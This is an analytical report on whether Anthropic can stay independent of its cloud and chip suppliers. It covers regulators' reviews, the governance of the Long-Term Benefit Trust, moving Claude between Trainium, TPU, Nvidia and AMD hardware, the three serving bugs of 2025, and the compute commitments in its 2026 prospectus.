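Having several investors may have helped Anthropic get these terms. Microsoft could demand a veto in 2019 because it supplied most of OpenAI's capital. Anthropic could raise money from Amazon, Google and many venture funds, and neither Amazon nor Google reached a 15 percent stake. This is an inference, since the negotiations are private. It is also a stronger argument for having several investors than for having several cloud providers, because Anthropic could have rented every chip from Amazon and still kept Amazon's stake small by selling shares to pension funds.

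### What the British and American authorities found

The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, looked at Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google in 2024. It can review a partnership as a merger only if one company has gained at least "material influence" over the other's policy, the lowest level of control that counts in British merger law. The deal must also be big enough in Britain, which at the time meant that the target had UK turnover above £70 million or that the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some category of goods or services.

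The CMA dismissed the Amazon case in September 2024 because it had no power to take it further. Anthropic's British sales were below the threshold, and the companies' combined share of supply was too small. The CMA therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. In November 2024 it dismissed the Google case because it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

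Only the CMA's Google decision is evidence about control, and it is fairly good evidence. A few months later, the CMA concluded that Microsoft did have material influence over OpenAI, so it could find influence without a majority of votes. But it never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The answer was more in doubt for Amazon than for Google, because Anthropic relied more heavily on Amazon, its primary training partner at the time.

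Both decisions are also out of date. Parliament has since raised the turnover threshold to £100 million a year, but if one percent of Anthropic's $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue came from Britain, Anthropic passed that threshold in three months, and the CMA could no longer dismiss the Amazon case because Anthropic's sales were too small. The CMA's finding about Google predates the much larger TPU orders that began in October 2025 and Google's promise in April 2026 to invest up to $40 billion more.

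The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked a wider question than the CMA. It ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships, and in January 2025 its staff published a report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. Because this was a study and not a prosecution, the staff could describe terms that fell short of control. They found that along with their financial stakes, cloud companies had obtained consultation rights and, in some cases, control or exclusivity rights. The developers had agreed to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The partners also shared confidential technical and business information that other companies could not get.

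A right to be consulted is much weaker than a veto, because if Anthropic has to consult Amazon before a major decision, it can still go ahead over Amazon's objection. But Amazon would learn of the plan early, and the objection would come from the company that supplies many of Anthropic's chips. The information rights could matter more over time, because Amazon and Google build competing models. FTC staff warned that partnerships like these could make it more expensive for developers to switch clouds and give the cloud companies an advantage over other AI developers.

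The staff report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as well as Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. To protect confidential information, it mostly describes the terms without attributing them to a particular company. So although the report is good evidence that such rights were common, it only weakly supports claims about what Google or Amazon in particular could do.

The spending terms have changed since the FTC staff described an arrangement in which a cloud company's investment came back to it as revenue. By 2026 Anthropic had committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's chips and cloud, about three times the roughly $33 billion that Amazon had invested or promised. Most of what Anthropic owes Amazon will have to come from customers and other investors.

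The US Justice Department came closest to ending one of these ties when it proposed in November 2024 that Google sell its entire stake in Anthropic. This was among the remedies it sought after a court ruled that August that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search. The department was concerned about competition in search, where AI products might become rivals to Google, and it did not have to show that Google controlled Anthropic.

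Anthropic asked the court not to force the sale, arguing that losing Google as an investor would make it harder to raise money and compete with larger companies. The department dropped the demand in March 2025, saying that a ban could have unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Judge Amit Mehta's ruling on remedies in September 2025 left Google's stake in place.

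Both sides of the dispute about Anthropic's independence can cite this episode. A company that felt trapped by Google might have welcomed a court order removing Google as a shareholder. Anthropic fought the order, though it did so because it needed the money. Its objection shows that in early 2025 Anthropic either did not see Google's shareholding as a threat or saw it as a smaller threat than a shortage of capital.

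The three authorities were applying merger law, which tests whether two companies have stopped being separate enough to count as competitors. They did not set out to measure the kind of independence at issue here, since a supplier can fall well below that threshold and still affect what its customer does. For example, if Google delayed late deliveries slightly longer for customers who annoyed it, Anthropic might be careful about what it said, and no merger test would detect this. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts also govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. He adds that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

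### Whether anyone can overrule the Trust

The Trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors and has no money at stake, so it is the main reason to think the board would resist a supplier. Mowshowitz doubts the Trust is as strong as it looks. On his reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them, and the trustees look like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

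凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, describes one way to overrule the Trust. One of the Trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the Trust appoints that person, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote.

A single seat matters because the Trust's majority is only four to three. Without a designated director who shares its view, the Trust can rely on only three directors, the same number that the general vote elects. The nominating committee is also not independent of the founders, since Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on it, according to the Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Nasdaq's rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the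 Trust controls most of its board.

The Trust had already let its board majority lapse for months. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October, leaving the board split three to three. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks ties as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have decided an evenly split vote during that period.

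Defenders of the arrangement can reply that these rights are a limited check on the Trust and can't be used to abolish it. The employees' vote covers only one of four seats, and the Trust can fill the other three as it likes. The charter that loops read had no clause allowing shareholders to override the Trust, and the Trust's special share could be converted into ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent. However, loops suspected that the agreement governing the Trust, which was unpublished at the time, lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties have to agree.

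Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the Trust, and they do not work for Amazon or Google. Mowshowitz's criticism is serious for anyone who wants an outside body to restrain Anthropic's management, but it does not show that a supplier could take control of the company.

A supplier might still gain influence over the people who do have votes. OpenAI's staff had no votes in 2023 but still forced its board to give way. Anthropic has since given its employees a formal vote on a seat that could decide the board's majority. Many of them presumably own shares whose value depends on a steady supply of chips. If the Trust wanted a director who would endanger the company's relationship with Amazon, the employees might vote against that director even if Amazon didn't ask them to.

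It is also unclear how much the Trust could do in an ordinary dispute with a supplier. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the Trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI interprets the prospectus as giving the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Both may be partly right. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give the Trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trustees could then try to stop the action through the directors they had chosen.

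Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit rule giving the board the final say on whether to release a dangerous model. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". OpenAI has since agreed with California's attorney general that its safety committee can halt a release.

The trustees keep suppliers off the board by deciding who sits on it, but they do not negotiate with suppliers. If Google offered to deliver TPUs earlier if Anthropic delayed a competing product, the offer would go to Anthropic's executives, and the trustees might not hear of it until the executives had answered.

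## Running Claude on several kinds of chips: whether Anthropic can switch

Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and Anthropic has started using AMD's GPUs as well. If Claude could run only on Amazon's and Google's chips, keeping those companies off the board would do little to keep Anthropic independent. Whether Anthropic could leave one of its suppliers depends on how much engineering the move would take and whether anyone else has chips to spare. In 2026 the move began to take much less engineering, but chips were still hard to find.

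### What moving a model involves

A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers, which is easy to copy to another data center. The software that carries out the model's calculations is harder to move because each family of chips needs its own.

Engineers write the calculations in a general programming language, and a compiler translates them into instructions for a particular chip. Nvidia's tools for this are part of its CUDA software platform, AMD's are part of ROCm, and Google's compiler for TPUs is XLA. To speed up a program, a compiler may also reorder its steps or change the precision of the arithmetic, so the same program can give slightly different results on different chips.

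Compilers rarely get the most out of a chip, so engineers write the most heavily used operations by hand, in short programs called kernels. A kernel that is fast on one chip may not run at all on another, even when the same company designed both. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) point out in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that the MI455X, the AMD chip Anthropic has ordered, has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, which Anthropic already uses, so it needs different kernels. Nvidia's newest chips are much closer to their predecessors.

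Number formats cause subtler problems. Models often compute in bf16, a 16-bit format that is fast but so coarse that 1.001 and 1.003 both round to 1. Some chips are built to work in fp32, a 32-bit format that keeps those two numbers distinct. If one step of a calculation uses bf16 and the next uses fp32, the two steps can rank two nearly equal numbers differently.

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so engineers divide it among dozens, and the best way to divide it depends on the network connecting the chips. Converge Digest describes Amazon's servers as groups of 64 Trainium2 chips that share a pool of memory. Google arranges 64 TPUs in a three-dimensional grid, then uses optical switches to join the grids into pods of up to 9,216 chips. AMD's new racks connect each of 72 GPUs to all the others through a single layer of switches. Nvidia has tied its communication software closely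 to its own networking hardware, which makes switching to other chips more expensive, according to IT之家's *Anthropic Claude仅用3天完成AI模型适配AMD GPU，英伟达CUDA护城河遇挑战* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Finally, Anthropic has to check that Claude gives equally good answers on the new chips. It has to compare quality over many answers rather than match the text, because tiny rounding differences can change a word early in an answer and everything after it. This comparison can miss faults that appear only occasionally.

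Training is harder to move to a new kind of chip than customer requests are. Anthropic can send one percent of requests to the new chips, watch the results, and then send more. A large training run is a single calculation in which many thousands of chips exchange results at every step, so all of it has to move at once. Meta uses Nvidia, AMD and in-house chips, partly to avoid depending on one vendor. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company had to adapt its systems from end to end to train models efficiently on AMD's GPUs.

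### The three bugs of 2025

In August and September 2025, Claude's answers got worse for some users, and Anthropic took weeks to find out why. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults.

| Fault | Where it arose | What it affected | Began | Main fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts | Anthropic's routing software | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% at the peak on August 31 | August 5 | September 4 |
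| Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers | Misconfigured TPU servers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 | September 2 |
| The most likely next word sometimes disappeared from consideration | Google's compiler for TPUs | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 | September 4 to 12 |

The routing fault had little to do with chips, but it affected the most people. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The fault had little effect on users who bought Claude through cloud marketplaces. At its peak, it misrouted 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's marketplace and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's.

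The compiler fault shows how porting problems arise. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible token, discards the least likely ones and picks at random from the rest. On TPUs, Anthropic saved time by using an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. Any mistakes were supposed to affect only tokens near the bottom of the list.

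The model calculated its probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's processors work natively in fp32, and the compiler converted some operations to fp32 to make them faster. Different steps then gave different results for which token was most likely, and the program sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related symptom in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper error in the approximate method.

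The fault was also hard to reproduce, because it depended on which operations ran before it and even on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower, and worked with Google's compiler team on a permanent fix.

The routing fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic corrected it, and the compiler fault lasted 10 to 18 days, depending on the model. Anthropic's privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, shows that the company was still adding to the list of affected models on September 12.

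These bugs suggest that Anthropic can't move work between chips at will. Two of the three came from running on TPUs, even though Anthropic had been a Google Cloud customer for about two years. Its benchmarks and safety evaluations had missed the decline that users reported. If Anthropic had to leave a supplier quickly, the model its customers used might behave differently from the one it had tested for safety, and Anthropic might not notice for weeks. It has since made its quality tests more sensitive and runs them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

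The incident also shows that Anthropic was already serving the same models on three families of chip in 2025, which is most of the engineering the switching test requires.

### Using Claude to do the porting

Anthropic's experience with AMD suggests that porting is getting much faster. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said at an AMD event that before the company ordered AMD's chips, one engineer connected a rack of MI355X GPUs to Claude, told it to get the machine working and left for the weekend. The performance of Anthropic's leading model on the rack kept "going up and up and up over the weekend", he said. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, added that Anthropic had turned down AMD's offer of engineering help (Fierce Network, *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*, 2026).

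Anthropic gave investors a more precise figure on a slide in its November presentation. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview, one of its models, took about three days to get another model running on the MI355X, which usually takes 6 to 12 months. Claude wrote nearly all the kernels, according to *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026).

Three days is a remarkable improvement, but the figure covers only one model and only prompt processing, the stage at which the model reads a request. Writing the answer is a separate stage that puts more strain on a chip's memory, and training is harder still. Anthropic was trying to sell shares when it published the figure, but it had little reason to invent it, since it had already ordered up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips.

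AMD may also be an unusually easy case. Shan and colleagues note that AMD publishes the code of its compiler and most of its kernels, which helps an AI system learn how the chips work. They also report that porting went badly for Microsoft a few years earlier. Microsoft tried AMD's MI300X in 2023, dropped it because of poor software and unreliable memory, and skipped the next two generations.

If Claude can do this work on every chip, the effort of porting will no longer be a good reason to stay with a supplier. Checking the ported code will probably still take longer than writing it, because evaluations miss faults like those of 2025.

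### Hold-up and Amazon's Trainium

Porting costs also affect what a supplier can charge. Once a buyer has invested in one supplier's design, the supplier can press for better terms because that investment is worth less anywhere else, a problem economists call hold-up.

Suppose two suppliers each offer a year of computing for $10 billion, and adapting Claude to either one's chips costs $2 billion. Before Anthropic chooses, neither can charge more than $10 billion without losing the order. Once Anthropic has adapted Claude to one supplier's chips, that supplier can charge almost $12 billion at renewal, because switching would cost Anthropic another $2 billion. If Claude could adapt itself to the other chips for $50 million, the supplier could add only about $50 million to its price.

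Anthropic has invested heavily in Trainium. In November 2024 it announced that its engineers were writing kernels for the chip and working with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, on later generations. This work presumably makes Trainium better at running Claude, so Anthropic would lose more by switching to another chip. Its agreement with Amazon also covers Trainium2 through Trainium4, so Anthropic promised to use some of these chips well before they existed.

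Some of Amazon's investments depend on Anthropic. Amazon built an $11 billion campus in Indiana mainly for Anthropic. The campus opened with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips and should eventually hold more than a million. If Anthropic left, Amazon would have to find other customers for the chips. That gives Anthropic some bargaining power, though less during a shortage of computing power, when other customers would be easier to find.

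Amazon's shareholding gives Anthropic only limited protection against price increases. Amazon owns about 15 percent of Anthropic, so for each extra dollar it charged, it would lose roughly 15 cents as a shareholder and keep the other 85.

A long contract can prevent hold-up by fixing prices in advance. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon lasts ten years, but outsiders can't tell whether it fixes prices. According to Rijo, Anthropic blacked out sensitive terms, such as the price of each pod of chips, even in the financing and leasing agreements it had to publish with its prospectus. There is no public sign that Amazon has used its position to raise prices.

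### Counting suppliers and chip designers

Anthropic's spending is spread unevenly among its suppliers. A September 2026 draft of its prospectus showed commitments of $161.2 billion to Broadcom, $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $84.5 billion to xAI, $31.4 billion to Microsoft and $20 billion to AMD, for a total of $518.2 billion.

Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of the total and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated. With s for each supplier's share,

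effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₆²).

Six equal suppliers would score 6, and a single supplier would score 1. Anthropic's squared supplier shares add up to 0.22, which gives an effective number of about 4.6, so Anthropic is well diversified by this measure.

It looks less diversified when the same money is grouped by who designed the chips.

| Chip | Suppliers | Commitment ($ billion) | Share |
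| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google TPU | Broadcom, Google | 272.3 | 53% |
| Nvidia GPU | xAI, Microsoft | 115.9 | 22% |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon | 110.0 | 21% |
| AMD GPU | AMD | 20.0 | 4% |

The effective number falls to about 2.7, and more than half the money goes to chips that Google designed.

Microsoft and xAI both supply Anthropic with Nvidia's GPUs, so they can safely be counted as Nvidia. How to count Broadcom is less certain. Converge Digest reports that one large Broadcom program, which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone help finance, uses Broadcom's "XPUs" and is separate from Google's TPU deployments. If all of Broadcom's leases were for a different chip, the effective number would be about 4.2.

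The grouping in the table is probably more accurate. When Anthropic announced its agreement with Google and Broadcom in April 2026, it described what it was buying as "next-generation TPU capacity", as quoted in Wccftech's *AMD's Instinct MI450 Reportedly Secures A Major AI Customer*. Broadcom also uses "XPU" as a general name for the custom chips it helps other companies develop, including the TPU. Even if some of the leased chips turn out to be a separate product, Broadcom would have helped develop both those chips and Google's.

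The draft is also out of date. A prospectus amendment of November 2 raised the Google commitment to $121.3 billion and put all of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The new Google figure hardly changes either result, but the September figures cover less than 60 percent of the new total.

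They also leave out Lambda and Volta, whose deals The Next Web put at $35 billion and $10 billion. Adding both deals raises the effective number of suppliers from 4.6 to 5.3, but the effective number of chip designers rises only from 2.7 to 2.8, because both companies use Nvidia's chips.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of capacity. Anthropic's agreement with AMD covers up to two gigawatts and its agreement with Microsoft up to one, yet the draft shows more money going to Microsoft. Contracts differ in length and in what they include, and Amazon's, for example, also covers ordinary processors.

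### One manufacturer

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures all these chips. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's MI455X uses TSMC's newest process, N2, and that all the competing AI chips use its previous one, N3. Measured by manufacturer, Anthropic's effective number of suppliers is therefore close to 1.

If an earthquake or a blockade stopped TSMC's factories, Anthropic could keep using the chips it already uses, but it would wait longer for nearly everything it has on order. Switching among its current suppliers would not help. Its competitors would suffer too, so Anthropic would not necessarily fall behind them.

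Unlike Google and Amazon, TSMC does not develop AI models or sell Claude, and it deals mainly with chip designers, so it has little reason to interfere in what Anthropic does. The bigger risk to Anthropic's independence is probably that these designers compete for TSMC's limited production slots. If Google and Nvidia both get fewer chips than they want, Anthropic can't make up a shortfall from one by turning to the other.

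AMD's racks also use Broadcom's network switches, because no other company sells suitable ones. They can need more than 550 other Broadcom parts to strengthen signals. Moving from TPUs to AMD would therefore still leave Anthropic relying on Broadcom.

### Spare capacity in a shortage

Anthropic can get extra computing at short notice, but at a high price. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, nearly 30 percent of its revenue. The November 2 amendment says that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. It lists this expense and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations as the two main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million.

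In one quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of capacity on the short-term market. Its commitment to Amazon averages about $11 billion a year over ten years, or about $2.75 billion a quarter. But Anthropic bought the short-term capacity on top of what its regular suppliers provided, and used it to keep up with growth. If Amazon had withdrawn that summer, Anthropic would have needed to find a similar amount again, in a market where it had already bid up the price.

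AMD could not have filled the gap either. Deployment of its first gigawatt for Anthropic begins in the first half of 2027. Shan and colleagues report that production of the new racks was slow and that AMD's software engineers were short of GPUs to test their code.

The largest reserve of computing power Anthropic controls is what it uses for research. In the first half of 2026, it spent about four times as much on computing for research and future models as on serving customers. If it lost a supplier that provided a quarter of its computing, it could in principle keep every customer and make up the difference by training less. Some of its research chips may be poorly suited to serving customers, and Anthropic is clearly reluctant to divert computing from research, since it let reliability suffer at peak hours in the spring of 2026. Still, this reserve makes it unlikely that losing one supplier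 could put Anthropic out of business. The loss could delay its next model, which is a serious threat to a company that earns most of its revenue from recent models.

Anthropic could probably switch chips for a modest share of customer requests. It already runs Claude on all the main chips, and it could move some traffic from TPUs to Trainium within days if it freed the Trainium chips. It probably couldn't switch a large training run or replace all of Google's capacity. More than half of its committed spending in the September draft was on TPUs, and no other designer had a comparable number of chips available. Replacing the TPUs would take years, however quickly Claude could write the kernels.

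This also limits how much Anthropic benefits from rivalry between suppliers. If Google raised its prices, Amazon would want the business but could take it only if it had spare chips. Hold-up can therefore happen even when porting costs nothing, because a supplier can charge more whenever its rivals have no spare capacity.

### Anthropic's own data centers and chips

Anthropic is trying to control more of its supply of computing power. It is working with Fluidstack, a British data center company, on a $50 billion program of sites in Texas and New York, designed for Anthropic's power, cooling and networking needs. These sites, together with the buildings Anthropic plans to lease through Anthropic Direct, would protect it if a cloud company kept scarce space for its own models.

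Anthropic still needs chips for the Fluidstack sites, and Converge Digest expects Broadcom's program to supply much of the hardware. If those chips are TPUs, Anthropic will still depend on Google's chip design even after moving out of Google's data centers. It also can't fill a building with just any chip, because racks differ in how much power and cooling they need. The reference design for AMD's new racks allows for 246 kilowatts.

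Designing its own chip would more directly address Anthropic's dependence on Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Anthropic confirmed on August 5, 2026, that it was building a chip design team, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*. It wants to develop chips and models together so that Claude runs faster and more cheaply. By November the team had 15 people and was using Claude to speed up the design, according to The Information, as summarized in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026). Anthropic has not disclosed a production date.

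The Information also reported that Anthropic had approached Samsung about manufacturing the chip (cited in 卜, *Anthropic确认组建自研AI芯片团队，采用“多芯片”策略支撑Claude扩张*). Samsung is one of the few companies whose factories could substitute for TSMC's, so a deal would give Anthropic a source of computing that does not depend on Taiwan. Even then, the chip would supply only part of what Anthropic needs. Anthropic told Business Insider that hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD would remain an important part of its expansion.

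The chip could help Anthropic even before it exists, because a buyer with a credible plan to make its own hardware can bargain harder over contracts that begin in a few years. Google and Amazon know from experience that such plans can succeed. But a custom chip also exposes Anthropic to hold-up, in which the manufacturer demands better terms once switching is difficult. Anthropic would design the chip around one manufacturer's process, and moving the design from Samsung to TSMC would mean redoing much of the work.

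## The 2026 prospectus: payments owed whether or not capacity is used

Claude is getting easier to move between kinds of chip, but most of Anthropic's contracts oblige it to keep paying a supplier it leaves. The September draft of its prospectus listed at least $518 billion of commitments to six partners over about a decade. About 80 percent of that was either non-cancellable or owed whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. By November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $900 billion. These sums are the best evidence for the view that buying from many suppliers adds to Anthropic's obligations, but they count against diversification only if a single supplier would have required smaller commitments.

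### What Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay commitments, which means Anthropic pays an agreed minimum even if it uses less. The terms below come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), which covers the October prospectus, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which covers the November 2 amendment.

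| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to remedy it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |
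| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others (more TPUs) | $125 billion to $150 billion, an estimate | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery, deployment and price |

Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon for any shortfall in its purchases. If it bought only $80 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe another $30 billion and get nothing in return, though the amount owed is subject to certain adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic can't end a contract just because it dislikes a supplier's conduct, and a supplier that breaks the contract can keep Anthropic bound by fixing the breach.

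Microsoft's contract is a little looser, because Anthropic can cancel capacity that never arrives. This could matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late, as Sean notes. Canceling would save Anthropic the money, but it would still have to find the chips somewhere else.

The minimums also weaken competition between suppliers. Once Anthropic has promised to pay Google for a certain amount of computing, using it costs nothing extra, so Amazon would have to offer its own chips almost for free to win that work. Amazon and Google can compete on price only for what Anthropic buys above the minimums.

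The largest item in the September draft is Broadcom's $161.2 billion, which is for leased equipment. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that, so it stands to lose heavily if Anthropic stops paying.

Broadcom also offers to lend Anthropic the rent. Rijo reports that its $42 billion of notes charge 9 percent interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed $10 billion this way and repaid it after five years, it would owe

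$10 billion × 1.09⁵ ≈ $15.4 billion.

The notes would help Anthropic through a bad year, but at the price of a larger debt to one of its main suppliers.

### Why the totals differ

Published estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to more than $900 billion, mostly because they include different items. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, adds up seven contracts for computing services and equipment. Kahn gives one total for cloud purchases and another that includes chip leases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the latest total.

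| Total | Document | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least $475 billion | October prospectus | Cloud purchases (Kahn) |
| At least $518 billion | September draft | Six partners |
| $630 billion | October prospectus | Seven service and equipment contracts, 70% of their value non-cancelable (Tully) |
| Up to $750 billion | October prospectus | Cloud purchases and chip leases (Kahn) |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 amendment | All purchase commitments and leases |
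| $900.9 billion | November 10 amendment | The same, updated |

Leases account for much of the difference. By the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub. Some of its power deals run for 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases, so Anthropic may still be paying for power long after it has replaced the chips.

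The contracts also kept growing. Microsoft's minimum was $31.4 billion in the September draft and $44.9 billion in the October prospectus. Google's rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week before the November 2 amendment.

These estimates also use "committed" loosely. Kahn counts $389.9 billion pledged to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, the sum of the four October figures, including all $120.5 billion for SpaceX. Anthropic could avoid most of the SpaceX amount by giving notice in early 2027. However, the $900.9 billion appears to leave out the extra TPUs for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic excluded from its table of obligations. Adding them would bring the total above $1 trillion.

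Anthropic owes this money over many years. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Payments under the existing contracts therefore average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, then drop to about $30 billion a year. Anthropic will almost certainly sign more contracts, which would add to these amounts.

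### How the payments compare with revenue

A simple way to judge the burden is to spread each cloud minimum evenly over its contract.

- Google: $121.3 billion over 7.3 years, or $16.5 billion a year
- Amazon: $110.0 billion over 10 years, or $11.0 billion a year
- Microsoft: $44.9 billion over 6.7 years, or $6.7 billion a year

The three minimums come to about $34 billion a year, or about $32 billion with the September figure for Microsoft. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, which is $67.8 billion at an annual rate. The minimums would take about half of that.

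| If revenue | Annual revenue | Three cloud minimums | All payments due by September 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| falls by a third | $45.2 billion | 76% of revenue | 156% |
| stays the same | $67.8 billion | 51% | 104% |
| doubles | $135.6 billion | 25% | 52% |

The cloud minimums alone understate the burden because they exclude the Broadcom leases, the SpaceX capacity, the buildings and salaries. The last column is more complete. It shows that if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic could not pay for its computing from sales alone. It would have to increase its revenue or draw on its savings.

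An even spread of payments is also unrealistic because Anthropic pays as suppliers deliver. Microsoft's term only began in November 2026. Late deliveries would delay some payments but leave Anthropic with less computing to sell.

### How long the reserves would last

At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion under its credit lines. It then received about $91.6 billion from its public offering, including the extra shares the underwriters chose to buy, and $26.0 billion from the private sale to its business partners (Anthropic, 2026). Excluding the credit lines, the total is just under $250 billion before fees.

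Anthropic's third-quarter costs, excluding computing and a non-cash charge for donations, were about $5.7 billion, or $23 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, subtracting these costs from it would leave about $45 billion a year for computing, or $192 billion by the end of 2030. With the reserves, Anthropic would have $442 billion, almost enough to cover the $451.6 billion due by then.

If revenue instead fell by a third and stayed there, the money would run out around late 2029. If revenue doubled and other costs held steady, sales would cover the payments without drawing on Anthropic's reserves.

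These rough sums leave out taxes, new orders, any cuts Anthropic might make and the extra TPUs. Paying for those TPUs would use up the reserves about a year sooner if revenue stayed flat. Still, Anthropic could probably go two or three years without growth before its contracts put it in serious trouble.

Anthropic's suppliers have promised more money, but they might not provide it in a slump. Zinner reports that Google can defer part of its funding if Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months misses a target, though Anthropic says it has beaten the targets in the past. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. With the $10 billion left from Google, the total is up to $25 billion, about a tenth of the reserves. Such conditional funding might have given a supplier real power over Anthropic in 2024, but it matters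 much less after the listing.

### The price of flexibility

Anthropic can avoid long commitments by paying more, as it did for the $5.0 billion of short-term computing that helped cause its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter. Anthropic has not published the size of the premium. If short-term prices were at least 13 percent higher than long-term ones, the same computing would have cost $4.43 billion or less under long contracts, and Anthropic would have at least broken even. The quarter was less alarming than the loss alone makes it look, because a $2.0 billion donation charge, which involved no cash, was larger than the whole loss.

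The choice between a fixed contract and a cancellable one depends on how long Anthropic expects to need the chips. Suppose a supplier charges $10 billion a year for a fixed five-year contract and $13 billion a year for one that Anthropic can cancel. The fixed contract costs $50 billion whatever happens, so the cancellable one is cheaper only if Anthropic cancels within about three years and ten months. A company should therefore pay the premium only if it is unsure of its growth and thinks it might want to stop early.

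Anthropic's largest flexible arrangement is with SpaceX. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. This is more than the minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. Anthropic could therefore cut its spending sharply within months if it had to.

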